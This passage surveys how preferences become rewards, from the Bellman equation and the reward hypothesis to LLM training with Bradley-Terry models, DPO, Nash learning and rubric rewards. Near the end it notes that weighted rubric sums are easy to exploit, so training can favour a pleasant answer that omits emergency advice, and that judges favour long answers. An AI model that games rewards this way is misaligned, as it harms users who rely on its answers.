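To measure distortion, we have to assume that people's utilities have a correct total, which rankings only partly reveal. Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, and the economist Lionel Robbins had argued in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". If they were right, a method that uses only rankings loses nothing by ignoring totals. Even if the utilities exist, people may not be able to report them, which is why voting methods normally ask for rankings. Voters who are asked extra questions about their utilities may then make up numbers on the spot.

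A defender of distortion can reply that nobody has to report their utilities, because the bounds cover every possibility. The utilities only have to exist and be comparable between people. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) shows that preferences without numbers can sometimes justify a common unit. If everyone prefers having more money, and giving everyone an extra £10 never changes how anyone ranks two outcomes, we can choose utilities so that the £10 adds the same amount for each person. But Caradonna and Raines don't claim that the £10 makes everyone equally happier, and a poor customer might reasonably object to treating the gains as equal.

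Several units may also be suitable, and they can lead to different choices. Caradonna and Raines show that adding interval utilities and multiplying them both correspond to adding comparable utilities, but in different units. Suppose one plan gives two customers utilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.45 each. The first plan has the higher sum (1 against 0.9), but the second has the higher product (0.2025 against 0.09). A designer has to decide which plan is better before calculating how far a method falls short of the best.

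The objection is weak for the pickup points if the aim is to reduce walking, because the distances exist whether or not anyone reports them. It is stronger for criteria such as journey time and jolts, where a total exists only if the customer's preferences include trade-offs like those in the conjoint measurement example. If the customer can't say, even after careful thought, how many minutes ten extra jolts are worth, there may be no correct total to compare with the robot's choice.

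## Long sequences of decisions and the need for a reward

An agent that acts over many steps has to combine results over time as well as across criteria and people. A delivery robot makes thousands of small choices in a week, and its owner can't rank every possible week in advance. Designers of learning agents therefore usually give the agent a number, called a reward, after each step and train it to maximize the total, a method called reinforcement learning.

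### The Bellman equation

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the rewards and probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Many designers use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as an immediate one.

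Suppose the robot has two parcels to deliver. It can take the first along the canal, for a reward of 6, or through the park, for a reward of 4. The canal route gets its wheels wet half the time. Delivering the second parcel earns 8 with dry wheels but 1 with wet ones, and postponing it earns 3.

We can solve this by working backwards. With dry wheels the robot should deliver the second parcel, so that state has a value of 8. With wet wheels it should postpone, so that state has a value of 3. The two first steps are therefore worth:

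canal: 6 + (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3) = 11.5

park: 4 + 8 = 12

The robot should take the park. The general form of this calculation is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

The equation adds the immediate reward to the value of the future, averaged over the possible next states. Rank labels can't be meaningfully added or averaged. If the canal earns 7 instead of 6, the five rewards keep their order, but the canal now has the higher total, 12.5 to 12.

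In return, the equation greatly reduces the computation needed. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to fix the agent's choices in advance, but the backward calculation evaluates only 200 combinations of state, step and action. A learning agent can use the equation without knowing the probabilities. In Q-learning, a common algorithm, the agent moves its estimate of an action's value slightly towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the best next action.

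### The reward hypothesis

In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts this hypothesis can only give agents goals that are comparable and commensurable.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which conditions preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They start from preferences between gambles over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. If these preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, every history has an interval utility. The designer could then set the reward for each step to how much that step raises the utility of the history so far. But that reward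 may depend on everything that has happened, so the agent would have to remember its whole past.

To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. For any step t and any two futures A and B, these gambles must be equally good:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ), or B alone with probability γ/(1 + γ)
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ), or A alone with probability γ/(1 + γ)

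Putting t in front of both futures in effect multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ, which may differ from step to step. If γ is 1, both gambles are coin tosses. Suppose t is an hour of charging. In one gamble, a coin decides whether the robot charges and then does job A, or does job B straight away. In the other, the jobs are swapped. The axiom requires the robot's owner to be indifferent between the two gambles, so the owner must not care which job the charging delays.

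Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward r and discount γ reproduce them through this formula:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

They also show that the fifth axiom is nearly the same as a simpler one: putting the same step in front of two futures never changes which is better. The simpler version explains where the sum comes from. If the extra step doesn't affect the ranking of gambles, the utilities of futures with and without it are two interval scales for the same ranking, so they can differ only by a change of the form u′ = au + b, where a is the discount and b is the reward.

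Anyone who accepts the axioms must therefore add up rewards. A fixed discount is a further restriction that designers usually adopt for simplicity. Like Savage's theorem, this theorem assumes a far larger ranking than most owners could provide.

### Which axiom to reject

Every axiom except transitivity excludes something a designer might reasonably want. Continuity excludes strict priorities, and completeness excludes preference gaps. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that may be incomparable, and note that theories without completeness have existed since Robert Aumann's work in 1962.

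Independence excludes limits on risk, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small constrained problem. In a similar example, the robot must maximise its earnings while keeping the chance of a broken parcel at or below 10%. Plan A earns £10 with a 5% chance of a breakage, and plan B earns £20 with a 15% chance, so the robot picks A. Now suppose there is an even chance that rain keeps it at the depot, whichever plan it has chosen. The chances of a breakage fall to 2.5% and 7.5%, so both plans are within the limit. The robot now picks B, which earns £10 on average compared with £5 for A, even though the rain affects both plans equally.

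The fifth axiom excludes any goal for which the past affects what should happen next. It is probably the easiest axiom to reject, since people often want variety or want to finish what they have started. But it is also the easiest to work around, because the designer can record the relevant part of the past in the state. Completeness is harder to work around, because if the owner has never compared two histories, giving the agent more memory will not supply the missing judgement.

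### Tasks that no reward can express

Suppose a security robot has two routes, the canal and the park, and should go out by one and come back by the other, in either order. Let the rewards be c₁ and p₁ for the canal and park on the way out, and c₂ and p₂ on the way back. The two acceptable patrols earn c₁ + p₂ and p₁ + c₂. The two unacceptable ones earn c₁ + c₂ and p₁ + p₂. Each pair sums to c₁ + c₂ + p₁ + p₂, so the acceptable patrols can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

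*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-state task with this structure. It also gives an algorithm that takes a known environment and a set of acceptable policies, and either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The algorithm runs in polynomial time because it only has to solve a system of linear inequalities.

They used the algorithm to test how common such tasks are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share was larger when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid with a fire in it, and slipped sideways 35% of the time. Over 50 runs, Q-learning with the algorithm's reward quickly found one of two very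 cautious acceptable policies. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. However, the comparison favours the algorithm's reward, because its designers had to know the acceptable policies in advance.

The patrol task is evidence about memory more than about numeric rewards. If the state on the way back includes the outward route, a reward of 1 for returning the other way expresses the task exactly. But this adds states, and their number can grow exponentially if the whole history matters.

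Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied three broader classes of aims. They ask whether a single reward can rank all policies as the designer would:

| Class | Example | What a single reward can express |
|---|---|---|
| Several objectives | strict priorities, or the best worst score | only weighted sums, apart from trivial cases |
| Attitudes to risk | a sure 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing | only the original total, rescaled or shifted |
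| Modal aims | always being able to return to the start | the aim in one known environment, but not in all |

The result on risk assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which is usual in practice. For example, suppose a cautious owner values a total reward by its square root. The sure 5 is then worth about 2.24 and the gamble is worth half of √11, about 1.66, so the owner prefers the sure 5. But the first point of reward adds 1 to the square root of the total and the second adds only 0.41, so the value of a step depends on how much the agent has already earned. Including the running total in the state solves this problem too.

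Modal aims concern what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. A designer who knows the environment can list every state from which the robot can return to the start and penalise the rest. But this is laborious, and the list would be wrong in a different building. Reinforcement learning is most useful when the designer doesn't know the environment that well.

Skalse and Abate set a demanding standard by requiring the reward to rank every policy correctly. If only the best policy matters, a suitable reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. For instance, the designer could give 1 for each action that the policy would take and 0 for every other action. Skalse and Abate reply that training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones. This is a good reason to care about the ranking, but perhaps not to require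 that all of it be correct. Some policies choose at random, so two policies can differ by an arbitrarily small amount on the top objective, and no finite weight on that objective can then rank every pair correctly, as in Debreu's counterexample. In a known environment with finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight can still select the best policy under strict priorities.

### Planning backwards without numbers

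Working backwards doesn't depend on rewards. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, consider an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps. Each policy produces a probability distribution over complete histories, and the designer ranks these distributions. An optimal policy exists if the ranking is a complete preference order and is consistent. Consistency, a weaker form of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence, means that mixing two distributions with the same third one may turn a strict preference into a tie but can't reverse the preference or break a tie.

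The result also does without continuity, so it covers two aims that no reward can express:

- One objective breaks ties on another.
- If a plan carries any chance of disaster, only that chance counts. Otherwise, expected utility decides.

The agent compares distributions instead of using the Bellman update. It starts at the last step and, for each possible history, picks the action that leads to the best distribution. It then moves back one step, treats its later choices as fixed, and repeats the comparison. Consistency guarantees that improving a later choice never makes the earlier plan worse. The Bellman equation is the special case in which the agent ranks distributions by expected total reward.

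Completeness and transitivity alone do not guarantee that one policy is best at every time. In Colaço Carr and colleagues' counterexample, the ranking places frequent use of a particular action higher if every possible history begins in a certain way, and lower otherwise. At the start, other beginnings are still possible, so the best plan avoids the action. Once the history has begun in the required way, the best plan uses it, so no policy is best at both times.

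The theorem shows that an agent can have a best policy without a reward, but finding it may be impractical. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, 20 steps can unfold in about a trillion ways. Colaço Carr and colleagues give conditions under which the agent can work from a short summary of its history. Roughly, the ranking must depend only on how often each action occurs with each summary, and the summary must contain everything needed to predict what comes next. They report no experiments. Their theorem also requires a complete ranking of the distributions the agent can reach, so it doesn't apply if the owner leaves some of them unranked.

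### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

If the owner rejects only continuity, most of the usual method survives. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that utilities then become lists of numbers, which the agent compares lexicographically. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend this to sequences of steps. They assume that past events don't affect preferences about the future, and derive the same kind of formula as Bowling and colleagues:

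u(e followed by h) = r(e) + Γ(e) × u(h)

The reward r is now a list with one entry per priority level. The discount Γ is a matrix that lets higher-priority entries affect lower ones but never the reverse.

Shakerinava and colleagues also describe a case in which one outcome is so bad that no gain on the others justifies any added chance of it. Two entries are then enough, one for the chance of avoiding that outcome and one for the expected reward. Suppose one route has a single road crossing and earns 2, while another has two crossings and earns 50, and each crossing carries a 10% risk of a serious accident. The chances of a safe journey are 90% and 81%, so the agent takes the first route. If both routes had one crossing, it would take the one that earned 50. The Bellman update keeps both numbers for each action, discards all but the safest actions, and chooses among those by reward.

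Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a single deterministic policy is then best from every starting state, as with ordinary rewards. An agent that maximises reward within a limit on risk may have no such policy, and may need to randomise. However, the proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at every level of priority. The agent in the safety example doesn't discount its chance of an accident, so the proof doesn't directly cover it.

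The paper contains no experiments, but it cites learning algorithms by other researchers. Joar Skalse and colleagues published a family of these algorithms in 2022, with convergence proofs and benchmark tests. In 2015, Wray and colleagues adapted the Bellman calculation to strict priorities, with some slack on each objective. The slack serves the same purpose as the thresholds in a rulebook, and it is even more necessary in learning because estimated values are hardly ever exactly equal.

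### Rewards that are only ranked

Sometimes a designer can rank the results of single steps but can't put numbers on them. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) shows what can go wrong if the designer makes the numbers up. In Weng's example, adapted here to the robot, the robot can either work steadily at each step for a small reward or hurry for a big one. Hurrying breaks the robot half the time, and it then spends the next step on repairs, which earn nothing. The discount factor is 0.5.

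| Rewards for hurrying, steady work and repairs | Value of always hurrying | Value of always working steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 10, 9, 0 | 16 | 18 |

The rewards are in the same order in both rows, but the best policy is different. This can't happen if there are only two levels of reward and every run has the same length. A designer whose robot either succeeds or fails at each step can therefore use 1 and 0 without further judgement.

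With more levels, Weng replaces the total reward with a count of how often each level occurs, still discounting later steps. Always hurrying gives 1.6 big rewards and 0.4 repairs, while steady work gives 2 small rewards. The Bellman calculation can add and average these counts without knowing what any reward is worth. The difficulty is then to compare the counts:

- Stochastic dominance doesn't rank these two policies. Hurrying produces more big rewards, but steady work produces more results that are at least small rewards.
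- A lexicographic order that counts big rewards first would choose hurrying, but it would also prefer one big reward to a hundred small ones.
- Weng proves that some numeric reward reproduces the ranking of counts if it meets conditions much like those that force a plan's costs to behave as sums.

The proof guarantees that a suitable reward exists, but the ranking of the levels doesn't determine which one it is.

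Weng proposes comparing each policy with a reference point. A policy's score is the chance that a result drawn from it is at least as good as one drawn from the reference. If steady work is the reference, steady work scores 1 and hurrying scores 0.8. If hurrying is the reference, hurrying scores 0.84 and steady work scores 0.2. Each policy scores higher than the other when it is the reference, so the designer's choice of reference determines which one ranks first. Weng, in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, concedes that this moves the difficulty from choosing rewards to choosing a reference point, though a reference may be easier to explain.

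That paper also proposes comparing policies by a quantile of their results. Hurrying produces a big reward 80% of the time, so it beats steady work when policies are compared by their median result. At the 10% quantile, hurrying results in a repair, so steady work is better. Linear programming can find the best policy, but the answer may depend on the agent's starting state. Another option is to ask the owner, during the calculation, about any comparison of counts that the ranking doesn't settle.

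### Plans that the agent wants to abandon

An agent can also apply a quantile to complete histories, which only requires ranking the histories from worst to best. But as in the example of the parcel thief, its preferences may then change as it carries out its plan. An example by Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, shows how. In each round of a game, the agent has two choices. It can take a prize of 1 and stop, or it can gamble. The gamble has a 10% chance of winning 1 and going on to another round, and a 90% chance of losing 1 and ending the game. Each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The agent is very optimistic and maximises the 95% quantile of its total:

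| Plan | Possible totals | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Take the prize at once | 1 for certain | 1 |
| Gamble once, then take the prize | −1 (90%), 1.9 (10%) | 1.9 |
| Gamble every round | −1 (90%), 0.1 (9%), more than 0.1 (1%) | 0.1 |

The agent prefers the second plan. If it wins the first gamble, under this plan it should then take the prize. But it now faces the same game as before, because the point it has won adds the same amount to every option, so it again prefers to gamble once and then take the prize. If it reconsiders in every round, it keeps gambling until it loses, which is the third plan, the one it ranked last at the start. An agent that maximised its expected total would take the prize at once and have no reason to change its mind.

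Gilbert and colleagues list three responses. The agent can reconsider at every step and accept results like this one. It can make a plan at the start and stick to it, an approach called resolute choice. Or it can look for a compromise that is reasonably good at every step. They adopt resolute choice. It gives the best result by the agent's original standard, but an owner who watches the robot halfway through may not understand why it is passing up an option it now ranks higher.

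Their program tries a target and calculates which policy is most likely to reach it. If the chance is high enough, the program raises the target, and otherwise it lowers it. About ten rounds find the best quantile to within a thousandth of the range. Each round uses a Bellman calculation with a value of 1 for reaching the target and 0 for missing it. These values make the average equal to the probability of reaching the target, without requiring any judgement about how much better one history is than another. But the state has to include what the agent has collected so far, which can make the problem much larger. Xu and Mannor prove in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* that maximising the chance of reaching a target total is NP-hard.

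Gilbert and colleagues timed the central calculation on random problems with 250 to 2,250 states, five actions and five steps, averaging over ten runs. They also tested it on a simulated data centre, where the program decided how many of up to 40 servers to switch on. The calculation took longer with more states, but was much more manageable for the data centre than for the random problems. On a problem with 100 states, the policy with the highest expected reward had only a low chance of a high total, while the policy for the 10% quantile achieved a better total in 90% of cases. All these experiments used numeric rewards, so they test the algorithm's speed and behaviour more than its use with ranked histories.

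### Comparing whole runs

Preference-based policy search needs neither rewards nor a Bellman update. The program runs two policies, asks its owner which finished run was better, keeps the policy that wins more often, and tries variations on it. However, a judgment about a run of a thousand steps doesn't show which steps were good, so the program may need many more runs than one that receives a reward at each step.

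Such comparisons can also be circular. Suppose each of three policies has three equally likely runs, and the owner ranks all nine runs from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

| Policy | Ranks of its runs |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 |

A random run of policy A beats a random run of policy B with probability 5/9. B beats C with the same probability, and C beats A with the same probability. Although the owner's ranking of the runs is complete and transitive, a program that keeps replacing its policy with one that beats it could cycle through the three forever. Comparing policies by stochastic dominance avoids such cycles, but it would leave all three pairs unranked.

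Programs that search ahead in games have a similar difficulty. Monte Carlo tree search plays out many simulated games and averages the results of each move. *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* (2019) considers games in which the results are only ranked, so the program can't simply average them. One alternative is to score each move by how often its results beat those of the other moves, with ties counting as half. Suppose one move leads to a big win or a heavy loss with equal probability, and another always leads to a draw. Each scores 0.5 against the other. If a third move always leads to a narrow loss, the drawing move scores 0.75 overall and the risky one 0.5. If the third move always leads to a narrow win instead, the risky move scores 0.5 and the drawing one 0.25. As with the Borda count, the order of two options depends on what else is available.

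## Language models trained on comparisons and rubrics

Chatbot developers also collect comparisons of finished runs, usually single written answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. Another advises the student to say they were busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it. An annotator picks the first, and the developer stores the question, the winning answer and the losing answer. Reinforcement learning needs a numeric reward, which this record doesn't contain.

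### From a comparison to a reward

Most developers get the reward from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of someone picking answer A over answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If 73% of people prefer A to B, the difference between their rewards is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. A 50% preference gives a difference of 0, and a 99% preference gives 4.6. Adding 10 to every reward leaves these differences unchanged, so the zero is arbitrary, as on any interval scale.

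One justification for the formula is that people perceive each answer's reward with random error and pick whichever answer looks better. The formula follows if the errors have a particular bell-like distribution. The reward difference therefore measures how consistently people choose, which may not be how much they care. If 99% of people prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, but they split 60 to 40 in a serious disagreement about medical advice, the reward difference is 4.6 for the spelling mistake and 0.4 for the medical advice.

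The percentages must also be consistent with each other. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the model implies that 88% prefer A to C. Suppose instead that 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. Each reward difference would have to be 0.85, but the three differences around the cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward, because each wins half of its comparisons overall. The model therefore predicts a 50% preference for every pair, as it would if people were indifferent. Zeng and colleagues point out that pooling several people's comparisons can produce such a cycle, through the voting paradox.

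In practice, developers train a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number for a question and an answer. For each stored comparison, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −ln P(winner beats loser)

The loss is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.31 if the winner's is higher by 1, and 0.05 if it is higher by 3, so a single judgement can only push the two rewards further apart. Opposing judgements about the same answers or similar ones are the main limit on the gap. The annotator who picked the polite apology decided which reward should be higher, but the size of the difference depended largely on other annotators.

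### What training does with the reward

The developer next adjusts the chatbot to maximise:

average reward − β × distance from the original model

The distance, called the KL divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the answers have moved. In the best solution, each answer's probability is its original probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give answer A or B, and A's reward is higher by 1. The trained model gives A 73% of the time if β is 1, 88% if β is 0.5 and more than 99.99% if β is 0.1. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. So β weighs staying close to the original model against reward, and comparisons of answers don't determine its value.

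Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It runs the same calculation backwards, from probabilities to rewards:

r(A) − r(B) = β × ln(new P(A) / old P(A)) − β × ln(new P(B) / old P(B))

Training puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the probabilities until they fit the comparisons. Suppose β is 1, the probability of A rises from 2% to 4%, and that of B falls from 2% to 1%. The implicit reward difference is then ln 4, or about 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% preference for A. DPO still gives every answer a single reward, so it can't represent cyclic preferences either.

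DPO may also leave more of the model's behaviour undetermined. In an example that Zeng and colleagues repeat, the original model gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, and the only comparison favours A over B. Training on a reward makes the model give A every time. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once B's probability is zero, however the model divides the rest between A and C, so the model could end up giving C, which nobody compared with anything. In an experiment they cite, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers from models trained by the two methods. The model trained by reinforcement learning won 42% of the time, the DPO model won 30%, and the rest were ties.

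### Optimising the comparisons themselves

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues drop the assumption that each answer has its own reward. Their preference model takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two copies of the chatbot. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, the result is a maximal lottery, which for the 70% cycle gives each answer a third of the time.

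The two approaches differ most when a cycle is slightly uneven. Suppose the share of people who prefer C to A drops from 70% to 69%. A now wins a slightly larger share of its comparisons than B or C does, so its fitted reward is the highest by about 0.01. A chatbot that maximises reward would always give A, although 69% of people prefer C to A. The maximal lottery barely changes, giving A 34% of the time, B 32% and C 34%. Munos and colleagues give a similar example with three types of users and argue that the mixture suits a divided population better.

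The method still trains on a numeric reward, the estimated probability of winning. As with maximal lotteries generally, it makes no difference how much better the winning answer is.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, simplify the procedure by having one policy play against itself. The program samples several runs, compares each pair, and rewards each run by the share of its comparisons that it wins. They prove that, with a suitable learning algorithm, the average of the successive policies approaches the maximal lottery even if the preferences form a cycle. In tests on simulated control tasks where several groups' preferences formed a cycle, training on a reward model always ended with a single choice, while self-play found the mixture.

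A third approach keeps separate scores for each answer but uses more than one number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each answer a short list of numbers. With two numbers per answer, (a, b) for the first and (c, d) for the second, the score for preferring the first is:

score = ad − bc

The score replaces the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the second number is 1 for every answer, the score is a − c, an ordinary difference in rewards. But two numbers per answer can also represent the cycle that a single number can't. If three answers are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next with a score of 0.87, which gives it a 70% probability of being preferred.

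### What these methods gained

Munos and colleagues tested 12 variants of their method on summaries of online posts. In 59.8% of comparisons, a larger language model preferred the best variant's summaries to those of a chatbot trained on a reward model. Plain self-play won only 48.9% of its comparisons. Picking the best of 12 variants probably inflated the top score a little, but the margin is well outside the sampling error of about 2 points.

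Later work mostly uses AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model on 805 prompts. Judges tend to favour long answers, so researchers also report a length-controlled win rate. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) brought Llama-3-8B to a length-controlled rate of 38.8%. *S-SPPO* (2026) reached 41.0% by correcting an instability that often makes plain self-play collapse. Nan, Li and colleagues identify a lack of exploration as another obstacle in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), and report that adding exploration improved on the reward-based and Nash methods they tested.

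These gains don't show that representing cycles helped. Zhang and colleagues' experiments are better evidence because they changed only the reward model, replacing a Bradley-Terry model with their own preference model. On data built to contain cycles, their model predicted 100% of preferences correctly, while the Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. In ordinary chatbot training, chatbots trained with the new model had higher raw win rates in all 12 comparisons but lower length-controlled win rates in 10. They also wrote longer answers, which probably explains much of the raw gain.

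In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) used experiments from 2024 to independently reproduce the practical version of the Direct Nash Optimization algorithm. Three rounds of training raised the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. Each result comes from a single run. GPT-4o also supplied example answers, rated the candidates and judged the final test, and other researchers have found that judges favour chatbots trained on the judges' own output.

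The practical algorithm is also much closer to ordinary reward training than its name suggests. An annotator model rates each answer separately, and the program pairs answers whose ratings differ enough, then trains on those pairs with a DPO update. Pairs from one set of ratings can't form a cycle, so the algorithm loses the main theoretical advantage of a Nash method before training starts. Tsai and colleagues say that it does not inherit the theory's guarantees. They also point out that a similar model trained with SimPO, which assumes an ordinary reward for each answer, had reached 44.7% against a different opponent.

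In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues still treated reward models and DPO as standard techniques. They presented Nash learning as an alternative that makes fuller use of inconsistent data but is harder to optimise. The published chatbot tests described here all used small models, with at most about 8 billion parameters.

### Slightly better, much better

A developer can also ask annotators how much better the winning answer is. Until recently, developers chose by hand how to convert these ratings into numbers. The Llama 2 paper tried requiring the reward gap to be larger by 3, 2, 1 or 0 when the winning answer was significantly, moderately, slightly or negligibly better. Other developers multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, or replaced the labels with probabilities such as 95% and 85%. No developer had asked the annotators whether "significantly better" meant three times as much as "slightly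 better".

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the conversion from the data. Their method places cut-offs along the reward difference, one for each step between labels. Suppose the cut-offs for slightly better, better and significantly better are 0.2, 1 and 2.5, and the difference between two answers is 1. The model then predicts these labels:

| Label | Probability |
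|---|---|
| Significantly better | 18% |
| Better | 32% |
| Slightly better | 19% |
| About equal, or worse | 31% |

Training adjusts the rewards and cut-offs together to match the predictions to the labels as closely as possible. On new data, the predicted label was within one step of the annotator's about 85% of the time, and the reward models usually matched or outperformed those with hand-set margins. The labels still have to mean roughly the same thing to every annotator. If some set of rewards and cut-offs fits every label, the training objective has no finite best solution, so the developer has to add a term that keeps these values small and also helps to set their scale.

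*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) changes the reward model's output instead. The model gives each answer a probability for every rating on an ordered scale, and training increases the chance that a rating drawn for the winner is higher than one drawn for the loser. This needs only the order of the ratings. The model was 2.9 to 7.4% more accurate than earlier reward models on several benchmarks.

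Reinforcement learning still needs one reward per answer, and reducing a distribution of ratings to one number can lose information about which answers are preferred. If three answers' ratings are distributed like the ranked runs of the three policies that beat one another in a cycle, the answers also form a cycle, but their average ratings are equal, so using the average as the reward treats them as equally good.

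### Tournaments that end in numbers

Comparisons are especially attractive for training agents on open-ended tasks, such as planning a trip, which have no single right answer. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts, scores each one separately, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Scores of 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same as scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would. If the agent is good enough that all its attempts score about the same, the judge's random errors determine the direction of training.

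*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks the attempts in a knockout tournament. With eight attempts, the program first compares the one the agent considers most likely with each of the other seven, and uses the results to seed the draw. The knockout then takes seven more comparisons, for a total of 14, whereas comparing every pair would take 28. In a test on travel planning, the tournament worked almost as well as comparing every pair (a 32.5% win rate against 32.9%).

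The program then turns each rank back into a reward. With eight attempts, the best gets 1, the next 6/7, and so on down to 0 for the worst. After the usual standardisation, the best attempt always gets about 1.53, and each later attempt gets 0.44 less than the one ranked above it. The steps are equal, as in the Borda count, so an attempt that barely won gets the same reward as one that was far ahead. If all eight attempts are equally good, the program still spreads their rewards over the whole range.

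Equal steps may be worth accepting for a steadier signal. On the travel benchmark, the tournament-trained agent won 41.8% of its comparisons with a baseline, while an agent trained with GRPO won 16.4%, no more than before reinforcement learning. On research reports, the figures were 64.3% and 25.2%. However, the tournament judge also received the agent's reasoning and tool use, whereas the GRPO judge received only the final answer. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of ranking from the benefit of giving the judge more information.

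### Written rules and their weights

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the judge with a program that checks the answer, but somebody still has to choose the numbers. Zeng and colleagues describe a reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in which the right format earned 1 point and the wrong one −1. A correct answer earned 2, a wrong one −1.5, and a missing or unreadable one −2, so even a wrong guess scores higher than no answer. A developer who would rather have the model admit ignorance than guess would need to swap the last two numbers.

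When no program can check the answer, developers can write down what a good one should contain. OpenAI did this for safety training in 2024 and called the method rule-based rewards. A language model checked each answer for features such as an apology or a judgemental tone. The reward included a weighted sum of the results, with the weights fitted to rankings of example answers.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to a separate checklist for each question and describes two ways to turn the checklist into a reward. With explicit aggregation, a judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. With implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole checklist, with each item labeled by importance (such as "essential"), and gives one overall score.

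Weighted sums let easy criteria make up for a critical one, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about chest pain. Advising emergency care has a weight of 5, and four minor criteria, such as a kind tone and clear definitions, have a weight of 2 each:

| Answer | Reward with a weight of 5 | Reward with a weight of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Only advises emergency care | 5/13 = 0.38 | 9/17 = 0.53 |
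| Meets only the four minor criteria | 8/13 = 0.62 | 8/17 = 0.47 |

If emergency advice had a weight of 5, training would favour the pleasant but dangerous answer. Any weight above 8 would give the advice strict priority, just as widely spaced weights do for a car's traffic rules. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also considers grouping criteria so that an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion in the group. An answer then can't make up for missing the critical criterion by meeting easy ones in the same group, but the groups themselves still have weights. Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights, but the standard formula raises any negative total to zero, so further faults don't lower the score of an answer already at zero.

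An overall verdict could handle the chest-pain case correctly without weights, since a sensible judge would fail an answer that omits the emergency advice. But the judge still trades off the other criteria, and a developer can't read those trade-offs from a list or change one without affecting the rest. An explicit sum makes the trade-offs easier to inspect, but it is also easier to exploit.

An explicit formula needs values for the judge's verdicts as well as weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) treats these as separate choices. A verdict can count as yes or no, as a grade, or as the judge's probability that the answer meets the criterion. When the judge is confident, its probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that they work almost like yes or no. The paper proposes limiting scores at typical low and high values for the current group of answers, so an answer's reward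 depends partly on which other answers the chatbot produced.

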